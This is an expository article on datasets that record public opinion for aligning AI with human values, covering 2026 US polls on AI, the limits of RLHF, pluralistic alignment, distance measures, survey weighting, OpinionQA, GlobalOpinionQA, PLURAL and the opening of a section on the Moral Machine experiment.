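# Datasets of a Society's Viewpoints for Aligning AI with Human Values

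## Recording a society's views as data

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about values, though, often even after hearing each other out, so developers have to ask whose values a system should follow. Some researchers respond by recording these disagreements. They gather opinion surveys, run mass choice experiments, hold public votes and moderated discussions, or catalogue the positions people take. They then train AI systems on the results, or check how closely a system's answers resemble those of real people. All of this work depends on turning views into data, and recent opinion polls about AI show what that involves.

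*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys about AI for Our World in Data. The Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its results, 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% the positive one (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 9% also chose the positive answer, "more good than harm", while 52% expected equal amounts of each. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered no middle answer, and 34% of respondents expected more good than harm. Of the other two surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had a middle answer, but the published results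 of the Ipsos poll behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) show none.

| Source | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | Harm or good from AI | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
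| Quinnipiac University | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not on offer | 34% |
| ABC News | Good or bad for society | 57% | none reported | 42% |

The second and fourth rows are the most similar, but they are not a controlled comparison, since one pollster used the web in May and the other the telephone in March, and the questions differ in more than the middle answer. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than four to one in the Gallup figures and by about 1.6 to one in the Quinnipiac University figures. If the middle answer accounts for most of that difference, mildly positive people must have chosen it more readily than mildly negative ones. All five polls lean negative, so someone who saw only one would get the direction of opinion right but could badly misjudge how lopsided it is.

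Each respondent in these polls has a *viewpoint*, which is a position on a contested question, with or without reasons for it. The *reference population* is the people whose views a dataset should represent, here the adults of the United States. The *response distribution* is the share of that population that gives each possible answer. For Pew's question, the shares are 0.52, 0.37 and 0.09, and about 0.02 did not answer. A response distribution applies to one question with one list of answers, and can't be used to determine how the same people would divide over a different list.

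Choosing the reference population takes as much care as the wording. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because, in one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew got 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Even with a sound sample, the majority view in a subgroup can be the opposite of the majority view in the whole population. In a Quinnipiac University poll, adults opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 51% to 36%. Generation Z, the youngest group, opposed it by 69% to 24%, while the oldest group, people born between 1928 and 1945, supported it by 47% to 32%.

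Views also change over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The national share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. Individuals' answers were less stable. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. Some of this change probably came from people who are torn between two answers and choose a different one each time. On another question, overall opinion did shift, with opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rising from 49% to 61%.

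### Values, preferences and forecasts

Only some of the answers a poll collects concern values. A *value judgement* is a claim that something is good, bad, right, wrong or more important than something else, such as "AI is bad for society". A preference is narrower, since it is what a person wants, often just for themselves. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Someone can prefer a human reader without thinking it is wrong for others to choose the AI.

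Factual opinions are different because the number of people who hold one doesn't affect whether it is true. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years. This figure is good evidence only of what the public expects. If a user asks a chatbot what AI will do to employment, the relevant evidence is about labor markets.

Real survey questions can mix these categories. A question about "more harm than good" combines a forecast with a judgement about what counts as harm, so two people with identical values can answer it differently because they expect different outcomes. Answers also depend on who is affected. In the poll that ABC News reported, 42% called AI good for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Concern is particularly hard to interpret. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73%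 were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. Ipsos asked interviewees to rate the risk of human extinction itself, and only 33% called it high. The two results are compatible, since a person can reasonably worry about an unlikely event if its consequences would be severe enough, but a dataset that labelled both "views on AI risk" would mix an attitude with an estimate.

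### How training on ratings reduces disagreement to a score

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. It can therefore answer the same question differently on different occasions, and it has its own response distribution, which researchers can estimate.

Developers usually then adjust such a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual steps. Developers collect people's comparisons between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to the pooled comparisons so that it predicts which answers people will prefer. Then they tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each answer gets a single score, which is the same whoever did the rating and whoever is using the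 chatbot.

The pooled ratings contain a good deal of disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that raters agree only 63–73% of the time across three well-known datasets, and attributes most of the disagreement to genuine individual preferences. Suppose agreement means the chance that two random raters pick the same one of two answers. If three quarters of raters favored one answer in every pair, that chance would be 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%. A reward model trained on such data would correctly learn which answer is more popular. The tuning that follows pushes the language model to give the popular answer well over three times in four, so its output rarely reflects the views of the other quarter.

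In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this method fits models to an "average" preference and treats human variation as noise. Some of it is noise, since raters get tired and misread questions. *Hidden Consensus* lists ambiguous wording among the sources of disagreement, along with subjective interpretation and plural values. But a reader can't tell from one pooled score whether raters were tired or disagreed on principle. *The Specification Trap* (2025) also objects that developers freeze the reward model before they use it as a target, so until they retrain it, it has no connection to the people whose ratings went into it. Views on data centers moved twelve points in four months, which suggests that this could matter quite soon on some questions.

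### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims a developer might pursue instead. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In its invented example, 50% of people would expand them broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions, and 20% would keep access as it is.

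A model with *Overton pluralism* presents the range of reasonable viewpoints, whatever their shares. It would give the same reply, containing all three positions, even if the split were 90, 5 and 5. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population agree with it, and they allow further restrictions such as safety rules. Somebody therefore has to decide which views fall inside the window, and a window that is too wide produces false balance by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Wu and Bodhwani propose two scores that detect opposite errors. Coverage is the fraction of human-supported positions that the model mentions, and validity is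 the fraction of the model's positions that people support. A reply that offered broad expansion, exemptions and a total ban on cars, which nobody in the example wants, would score two thirds on both.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model faithfully takes up a viewpoint when asked. If a user tells it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it explains that priority and reasons from it coherently. A model's answers may change a lot when a prompt names a social group and still be stereotypes, so Wu and Bodhwani want evidence that the answers have moved toward those that members of the group really give. Developers must also decide which viewpoints a user may request.

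Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer about as often as a reference population does, or P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x) for model M, population H, question x and answer y. In a hundred separate conversations, it would favor broad expansion about fifty times, exemptions thirty times and the present arrangement twenty times. This is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a population, but it seems odd as advice to one resident, since the reply would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that the model will often express common opinions even when they are harmful, and that nobody has settled which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

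### What each kind of record stores

Frequency matching requires data on what share of people hold each view, while an overview of reasonable positions requires the positions themselves, preferably with the arguments behind them. Existing datasets fall roughly into five kinds.

| Kind of record | What one entry holds | Shares | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | A person's pick from a fixed list | Yes | Rarely |
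| Choices | A person's pick between outcomes or between chatbot replies | Yes, for the options on offer | Seldom; analysts infer them |
| Votes | A person's approval or rejection of a proposal | Yes, among those who vote | Rarely |
| Deliberation records | Statements, votes and revisions from people who discussed a question | Yes, for the group that took part | Yes |
| Perspective catalogues | A viewpoint or value that bears on a question | Usually not | Often |

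OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, two collections of poll questions for testing language models, belong in the first row. PRISM, which links people's profiles to their ratings of chatbot replies, belongs in the second.

The entries under "reasons" need some qualification. Quinnipiac University did ask the 65% of Americans who oppose an AI data center in their community why they oppose it. Of these, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the pollsters supplied those three reasons, so an opponent who distrusts the company building the center could not give that as a reason. The same limit applies to choices because, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, respondents cannot select a viewpoint that never appears among the candidates. A dataset can therefore have very diverse participants and a narrow range of opinions. Researchers also cannot recover reasons from shares afterwards. A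 model may reproduce the 50, 30 and 20 shares exactly and still give arguments for each position that its supporters would not recognize.

Perspective catalogues have the opposite gap. They can show that a position exists and the reasons for it, but not how many people hold it. In a catalogue of twenty viewpoints, the rarest could belong to a third of the public or to a handful of people.

Some researchers try to fill gaps with *simulated respondents*, which are language models that answer a survey as a person of a given description would. If the description comes from one real person's data, the result is called a "digital twin". A simulated respondent is a prediction about people, based partly on records like those above. Even if a set of simulated respondents is varied and plausible, it is not evidence of how common each type of person is in the population.

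### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

To judge whether a model matches a population, researchers need a measure of how far apart two response distributions are. A common one is the *total variation distance*. For distributions P and Q over the same answers y, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. It equals the smallest share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The formula includes the half because each move is counted twice, once in the category the answer leaves and once in the category it enters. In the trend that McClain and Park report, the "more concerned" share rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026 and the unlisted remainder rose by about two, while the middle answer lost eight points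 and the "more excited" answer lost nine. About 17 points therefore moved between categories, which gives a distance of about 0.17.

A low total variation distance can hide a serious omission. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a question with three answers, which people choose in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). The differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1, which looks like a close match even though the model gives zero probability to the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is also at a distance of 0.1, but it includes every answer. Another standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the people, separates the two cases because it becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. However, it overreacts to rare views, since it would also be infinite if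 only one respondent in a thousand had chosen the missing answer. Reporting the total variation distance together with a list of the missing answers seems more informative.

Errors for different groups can also cancel out in the figure for the whole population. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a population consists of two groups of equal size. In one, 80% choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts 50% for the whole population, so its distance from the population is zero, although its distance from each group is 0.6. The human figures are also estimates. Quinnipiac University gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for its full sample, and margins for small groups are wider, so a difference of a point or two between models may mean very little.

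### Three meanings of a group's judgement

The statement "Americans think AI is bad for society" attributes a value judgement to a group. Such a *collective value judgement* can mean the share of members who give each answer, the result of a voting rule, or the verdict members reach after deliberation. A dataset or model may represent one of these well and the others poorly.

Predicting how many people hold each view is different from predicting the result of a vote. If 51% of people favor a proposal and a model predicts 49%, the total variation distance is only 0.02, but the model predicts the wrong winner. A prediction of 95% gets the winner right, but the distance is 0.44. With more than two options, even exact first-choice shares may not determine the result, because it can depend on the voting rule even when opinions stay the same. Suppose that 45% of residents put broad expansion of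 car-free streets first, 30% put exemptions first, and 25% put keeping the present access first. Broad expansion wins if only first choices count. But if everyone outside the exemptions camp ranks exemptions second, exemptions would win head-to-head votes against broad expansion by 55% to 45% and against present access by 75% to 25%. Predicting those results requires full rankings, and an ordinary survey records only the first choice.

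Deliberation can change people's opinions. If the residents met and half of the supporters of broad expansion were persuaded to support exemptions instead, the exemptions camp would grow from 30% to 52.5%. The discussion might also harden everyone's position, or raise a fourth option that no pollster had listed. A survey taken beforehand, however large and well sampled, would not show which of these would happen.

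## National and global opinion surveys

Much of the research that compares language models with public opinion relies on two survey programs, the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The World Values Survey asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and morality. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) reports seven waves of it, in more than 120 societies, and 290 questionnaire items. In each country, trained staff interview a nationally representative sample face to face, typically 1,200 people or more, according to Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) in *PLURAL*. The American Trends Panel is a standing, invitation-only group of US adults who answer Pew's questionnaires online. Pew recruits the members offline by random sampling, as Mercer (2026) explains in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents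 in Online Opt-In Polls*.

### From a sample to population shares

In a probability survey, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If a pollster invites one in 10,000 urban adults and one in 5,000 rural adults, each urban respondent represents 10,000 people and each rural respondent represents 5,000. These numbers are the starting weights. Some people decline to take part, which skews the sample, so the pollster adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches census figures for characteristics such as age, sex and education. The estimated share for an answer is the total weight of the people who chose it divided by the total weight of everyone who answered.

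For example, a survey of 1,000 people might reach 300 adults under 50 and 700 older ones in a country where each group makes up half of the adult population. Each younger respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group agree with a statement, the raw figure is 46% and the weighted figure is 50%. Weighting improves the estimate only if the younger people who answered resemble the younger people who didn't.

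The margin of error describes how far chance alone is likely to move the result. For a share p from a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,200 people and a share of 50%, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points. Unequal weights widen the margin because the estimate depends more on fewer people. In the example above, the 1,000 interviews give about the same precision as 840 equally weighted ones, so the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.4 points.

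The margin of error is much larger for subgroups. A group with 100 respondents has a margin of almost ten percentage points, and halving that margin would take four times as many interviews. A national sample of 1,200 can describe men and women fairly well, but may contain only a few dozen members of a small religion. The margin also covers only random sampling error, so it excludes other errors such as false answers.

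### Respondents who don't answer truthfully

People sign themselves up for opt-in polls, usually for a small reward. These polls attract what Mercer calls bogus respondents, who click through as many surveys as possible without trying to answer truthfully. In a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults that he studied, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

Mercer compared three ways of removing such people. The first used trap questions, like the one about the space station, to which the true answer is almost certainly no. The second used a commercial system that checks people before a survey starts. The third kept only respondents whose names and addresses matched a national file of registered voters. He then counted how many of the remaining respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. He also measured how much more often people said that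 undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that answer came first on the screen.

| Screening | Respondents removed | Yes to ten or more questions | Effect of answer order | Harris's lead over Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 9 points | 0 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Automated check | 48% | 2% | 5 points | 6 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 14 points | 7 points |

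Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse. About half of the sample refused to give a name and address, and most of them were genuine respondents who valued their privacy. Many bogus respondents gave details that matched somebody in the file.

In the last column, every method surprisingly moved the result away from the actual outcome of the 2024 election, which Trump won by about two points. Harris voters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, but bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the individual answers are sound. Mercer suspects that many bogus respondents name the winner, because such respondents favored Biden in an earlier study of the 2020 election.

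Bogus respondents also tend to claim that they are young or Hispanic, perhaps to qualify for surveys that seek those groups. Among supposed 18- to 29-year-olds, answers to the immigration question shifted by 15 points when the order of the options changed. Bogus respondents probably also explain the poll in which a fifth of young Americans appeared to call the Holocaust a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) traces that result to an opt-in survey by The Economist and the polling company YouGov, and describes it as almost certainly wrong. A developer who used such data to check whether a model represents young people would largely be comparing it with people who were not young and were not answering the question.

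### Putting Pew's questions to a language model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls. For each question, the dataset gives the weighted response distribution of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

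To get a model's response distribution, Santurkar and colleagues gave it a question with lettered options and a final line, "Answer:", and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. They converted these probabilities from logarithms and rescaled them to add up to 1. One question asks how much the ease of getting guns legally contributes to gun violence. When the prompt told an OpenAI model to answer as a Democrat, the logarithms for "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all" were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8, which become probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45 for the first two answers and practically zero for the others. The researchers left refusals out of this calculation and compared them separately.

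Next they needed a distance between the model's distribution and the public's. Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers. If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" and one that always answered "not at all" would both be at the maximum distance of 1. They chose the *Wasserstein distance* instead, which counts how many answers have to move and how many steps each must travel along the scale. For ordered answers, it is the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions:

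W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

Here F_P(k) is the share of P on answer k or earlier answers. In the gun example, the distances are 1 and 3. The alignment score for a question is 1 minus the distance divided by the largest possible distance, which is N − 1 for N answers. This gives 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second. The overall score is the average over all questions. It relies on the assumption that neighboring answers are equally far apart, so the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as the step from "not too much" to "not at all".

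GlobalOpinionQA, an international counterpart, uses another measure. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, subtract the *Jensen–Shannon distance* from 1. To calculate this distance, one first averages the two distributions into a midpoint M = ½(P + Q), then takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from the midpoint:

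JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M))

With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 to 1. It is always finite because the midpoint assigns nonzero probability to any answer that has it on either side.

The choice of measure affects which mistakes look serious. Suppose people choose among four ordered answers in the proportions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and three models each misplace a tenth of the answers.

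| Model's prediction | Error | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | Moves a tenth by one step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | Moves a tenth from one end to the other | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) | Leaves out the rarest answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The Wasserstein distance is most sensitive to a model moving people's answers to the opposite end of the scale, while the Jensen–Shannon distance is most sensitive to a model leaving out a minority's answers. Because the two datasets use different distances, their scores can't be compared directly, even for the same model and country.

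### What the early tests found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of them long obsolete. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in opinion to the overall US public than any model was. On most topics, the gap between model and public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained only on internet text came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models that were also trained on human feedback came closest to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and resembled the public less overall. Every model poorly matched the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

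One of the newer OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approving of Joe Biden. Its answers matched the most common view among Democrats but varied far less than Democrats' own views do. Telling models to answer as a member of a group improved the match slightly. The models still matched some groups better than others, even though the researchers tried three ways of doing this for each question and counted only the best.

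GlobalOpinionQA extended the comparison to other countries with 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Durmus and colleagues put them to a single Anthropic model in three ways. With the original wording, its answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of countries where people speak those languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond made the answers more similar overall to that country's, but the model sometimes gave a stereotyped answer where the country was divided. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. When the researchers asked the model to answer as a Russian,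 it gave those answers probabilities of 74% and 0.5%.

Researchers still use the dataset. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for instance, tests its method on 2,088 of the questions, which yield 28,763 country-question pairs. Later work has found the same excessive concentration in newer models. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how evenly six models spread their answers, on a scale from 0 (a single answer) to 1 (equal shares for every answer). Across three datasets, the average score was 0.32 for the models' answer probabilities and 0.75 for people's answers.

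Liu and colleagues also asked the models to state the percentage they expected for each answer. These stated shares were much closer to the survey results than the answer probabilities, and if anything too even, at 0.85. But when three of the models had to represent a given country, the answer with the largest stated share differed from the one the model would actually give on 37% of World Values Survey questions. A high score for stated shares is therefore good evidence that a model can forecast a survey, but a poor guide to the opinions a user will meet in conversation.

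### How a good score can mislead

A model can match the overall figure for a population exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the real figures for two equal groups are 80% and 20%, and the model swaps them, so it matches the total but is off by 60 points for each group. A model that predicted 50% for both groups would also match the total, but would be off by 30 points for each.

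Scoring each group separately is the obvious remedy, but small samples then become a problem. If 80% of a group favor an option and the survey reached 100 of its members, the survey's figure will typically be about three points off. An error of three points would be hard to distinguish from that sampling noise, though an error of 60 would be clear. Subdividing a sample further eventually means measuring which people happened to answer, because each group shrinks. Wu and Bodhwani point out that dividing people by age, gender and religion together leaves far fewer respondents in each group than dividing them by gender alone.

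The distribution of a country's answers can also inflate its score. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the answer shares stated by one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, matched their World Values Survey responses. Mongolia came second, just behind the United States, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. This seems to be because both Mongolians' answers and the model's stated shares are spread almost evenly over the options. Giving every option the same share, which requires no information about people's opinions, also scores well against Mongolia.

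| Country | Model's score | Score of equal shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

Judged by the difference, Mongolia belongs near the bottom of the ranking with Myanmar. Liu and colleagues correct the problem by mixing the stated shares with the model's answer probabilities, and Mongolia then falls to tenth place. The anomaly was worst in this model, as the other five had placed Mongolia between eighth and 26th before the correction. Across their three main datasets, however, the mixture is somewhat further from people's real answers than the stated shares alone, with a total variation distance of 0.34 instead of 0.29. Publishing the score that equal shares would get beside each country's result would be simpler and would expose the same flaw. The Western lean that Durmus and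 colleagues found does not depend on this flaw, since the United States stays near the top and Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stay at the bottom either way.

Another weakness is that all these scores treat each question separately. Suppose half of a population supports a carbon tax and half supports nuclear power. The same people might support both, or everyone might support exactly one. The shares are identical in these two societies, but their politics would be very different.

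Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such connections. They took ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, and calculated each group's average answer to World Values Survey questions. For every pair of questions, they then measured how strongly the groups' averages rose and fell together. They compared the resulting table of correlations for people with the one for a model. Two random halves of the human data agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999, and shuffled data did not agree at all.

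The models' scores were much closer to that of the shuffled data. A small model given a description of each group in its prompt scored 0.158. Versions of it trained on Reddit posts by members of the groups scored 0.090, although their shares on individual questions were closer to the real ones for most groups. The experiment shows that a developer could improve the usual score while making the overall pattern of opinions less realistic. However, it doesn't establish what larger models can do, because each correlation is based on only ten averages, the groups overlap, and all the results come from one small model.

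### Whether a question measures the same thing in every country

So far, the survey answers have served as the truth that models should match. International comparisons raise a doubt about that truth, because the same question may not measure the same thing in different countries. Survey researchers call the desired property *measurement invariance*, and they usually define it with a factor model. Suppose several questions are meant to measure one underlying value, such as support for personal freedom. The answer of person i in country c to question j is then

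x = τ_jc + λ_jc η_i + ε

where η_i is how strongly the person holds the value and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading λ_jc is how much the answer rises when the value gets stronger, and the intercept τ_jc is the answer expected from someone whose η is zero.

Researchers fit this model to several countries at once and test how much worse the model fits when the parameters have to be equal across countries. If the loadings are equal, they can compare how the value relates to things like income in each country. To compare the average strength of the value between countries, they need equal intercepts as well. Suppose two countries both average 6 on a ten-point question about whether divorce is justifiable, and the loading is 2 in both. If the intercept is 4 in the first country and 5 in the second, the average strength of the value is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second,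 so support for personal freedom is twice as strong in the first country despite the identical average answers. Translation, local law or pressure to give a respectable answer could each raise an intercept.

Political scientists have argued for a decade about whether the best-known indices from the World Values Survey are comparable across countries. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to rank countries on self-expression values, and Welzel later developed a related index of emancipative values, which covers personal autonomy, gender equality, free choice in private life and a say in public decisions. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested such indices in 2015 and concluded that they were not comparable across the full range of countries. The methodologist Maksim Rudnev, who had tried a similar test, reports in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016) that his models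 did not produce a solution because the countries differed too much.

Welzel and Inglehart (2015) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the test is the wrong standard. They reject the assumption that the questions in an index must go together among individuals before a country's average can mean anything. They judge the average by whether it is related to other facts about countries as theory predicts. Their example is the index of emancipative values, which can fail the first requirement entirely and still do very well on the second. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that the usual tests lead scholars to discard measures with strong and meaningful links to the outside world.

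Part of the disagreement is about what an index is. In the factor model, a value causes the answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. An index can also work like a cost-of-living index, which adds up rent and food prices without assuming that they share a hidden cause. Welzel and colleagues took this second view of value indices in 2021. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) object that Welzel and colleagues gave this view too little theoretical support and ignored the difficulty of validating such an index. They also give two examples in which ignoring a lack of invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. *Against the Mainstream* (2023) maintains the opposing position.

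Welzel and Inglehart are right that an index can be useful for predicting how countries differ even if its parts are not correlated within each country. But a strong link to, say, democracy doesn't show that respondents in two countries understood a question in the same way, since whatever distorts the answers could also be related to democracy. In AI research, GlobalOpinionQA compares the shares that choose each answer, which requires no factor model. The objections of Alemán and Woods do apply to claims that a model holds "Swedish values" or is closer to one culture than another, because those are claims about the values underlying the answers.

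### Turning survey answers into training examples

Survey answers are easy to use for testing a model but harder to use for training one, because the usual training methods need comparisons between replies, while a survey records that someone "agrees strongly" with a statement. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL to solve this problem. They started from the combined World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which cover 156,658 people in 92 countries. The dataset released so far uses answers from 2,000 of them, 100 from each of 20 countries.

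Agarwal and colleagues sorted the survey questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. This removed questions about factual perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, and personal matters, such as belief in God. The boundary was not always clear, and the two researchers who labeled the groups initially agreed on about 80% of them. Next, they gave a language model one person's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. The model wrote five scenarios in which that person might ask an AI for advice, each with a preferred reply that fits the person's answers and a rejected reply that contradicts them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. This procedure yields at most 410,000 examples, although Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000.

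In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it. It warns that the worker could be fired, recommends official complaint procedures and mentions the stress of confrontation. A language model supplied these reasons; the survey recorded only answers to fixed questions. The respondent might have had different reasons, such as loyalty to an employer or distrust of the organizers.

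The conversion also makes opinions stronger. The instructions tell the model to "take sides" and to argue forcefully for the selected answer, so a person who leaned slightly one way can end up with a reply as firm as that of someone with strong convictions. Still, Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the person's answers, despite occasional errors such as a scenario with a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Much of the difference between countries also remains. A simple statistical classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from in 89% of cases using the original answers and in 78% using the synthetic replies, compared with 20% for guessing.

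Developers can use PLURAL to change a model's behavior. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the dataset's examples from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. They then tested the models against GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions from 1 to 7. Training reduced the average distance from the target country's scores by between 16% for Japan and 28% for India. In a size-matched comparison for India, PLURAL reduced the distance by 18%, while examples that a language model wrote from invented Indian personas reduced it by only 7%, so the real survey answers contribute something.

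People from three of the countries also compared replies and said which was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's reply over the original's 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The researchers selected the prompts on which the models' scores differed most, so the figure probably overstates the difference a user would notice.

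The five trained models nevertheless differed far less than the five countries do. On the GLOBE scales, the average gap between two countries is 0.49 points, while the average gap between two trained models was only 0.09, or 18% as much. The Indian model moved at least 0.36 points from where it started, four times the average gap between the trained models, so most of what training changed was probably common to all five. It also finished 0.94 points away from India's scores, nearly twice the average gap between two countries. Training the models to imitate only the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, kept up to 30% of the variation between countries, so the training method accounts for some of the loss.

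Differences of opinion within a country are also hard to preserve. PLURAL contains the individual answers of 100 Indians, and the synthetic data largely keeps the spread among them. A sample of 100 can match a country's mix of sex, age and education, but its margin of error on any opinion is about ten percentage points. Training then pools everyone's answers into one Indian model, which Agarwal and colleagues compare with a single average profile for the country. If 60 respondents put family before work and 40 put work first, the model is trained on both answers, but the procedure doesn't require it to put work first 40% of the time.

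## The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, recorded people's choices between conflicting values. Unlike answers to a survey question about a single value, these choices can show how much of one value people would give up for another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

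Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The user must choose whether the car stays on course, killing one group of characters, or swerves, killing another. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

The groups contain one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The last one mixes characters at random. In every dilemma, the software also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In dilemmas about gender, it matches each woman with her male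 counterpart, such as a female doctor with a male doctor, so the two groups don't also differ in age or profession.

### Isolating the weight of one attribute

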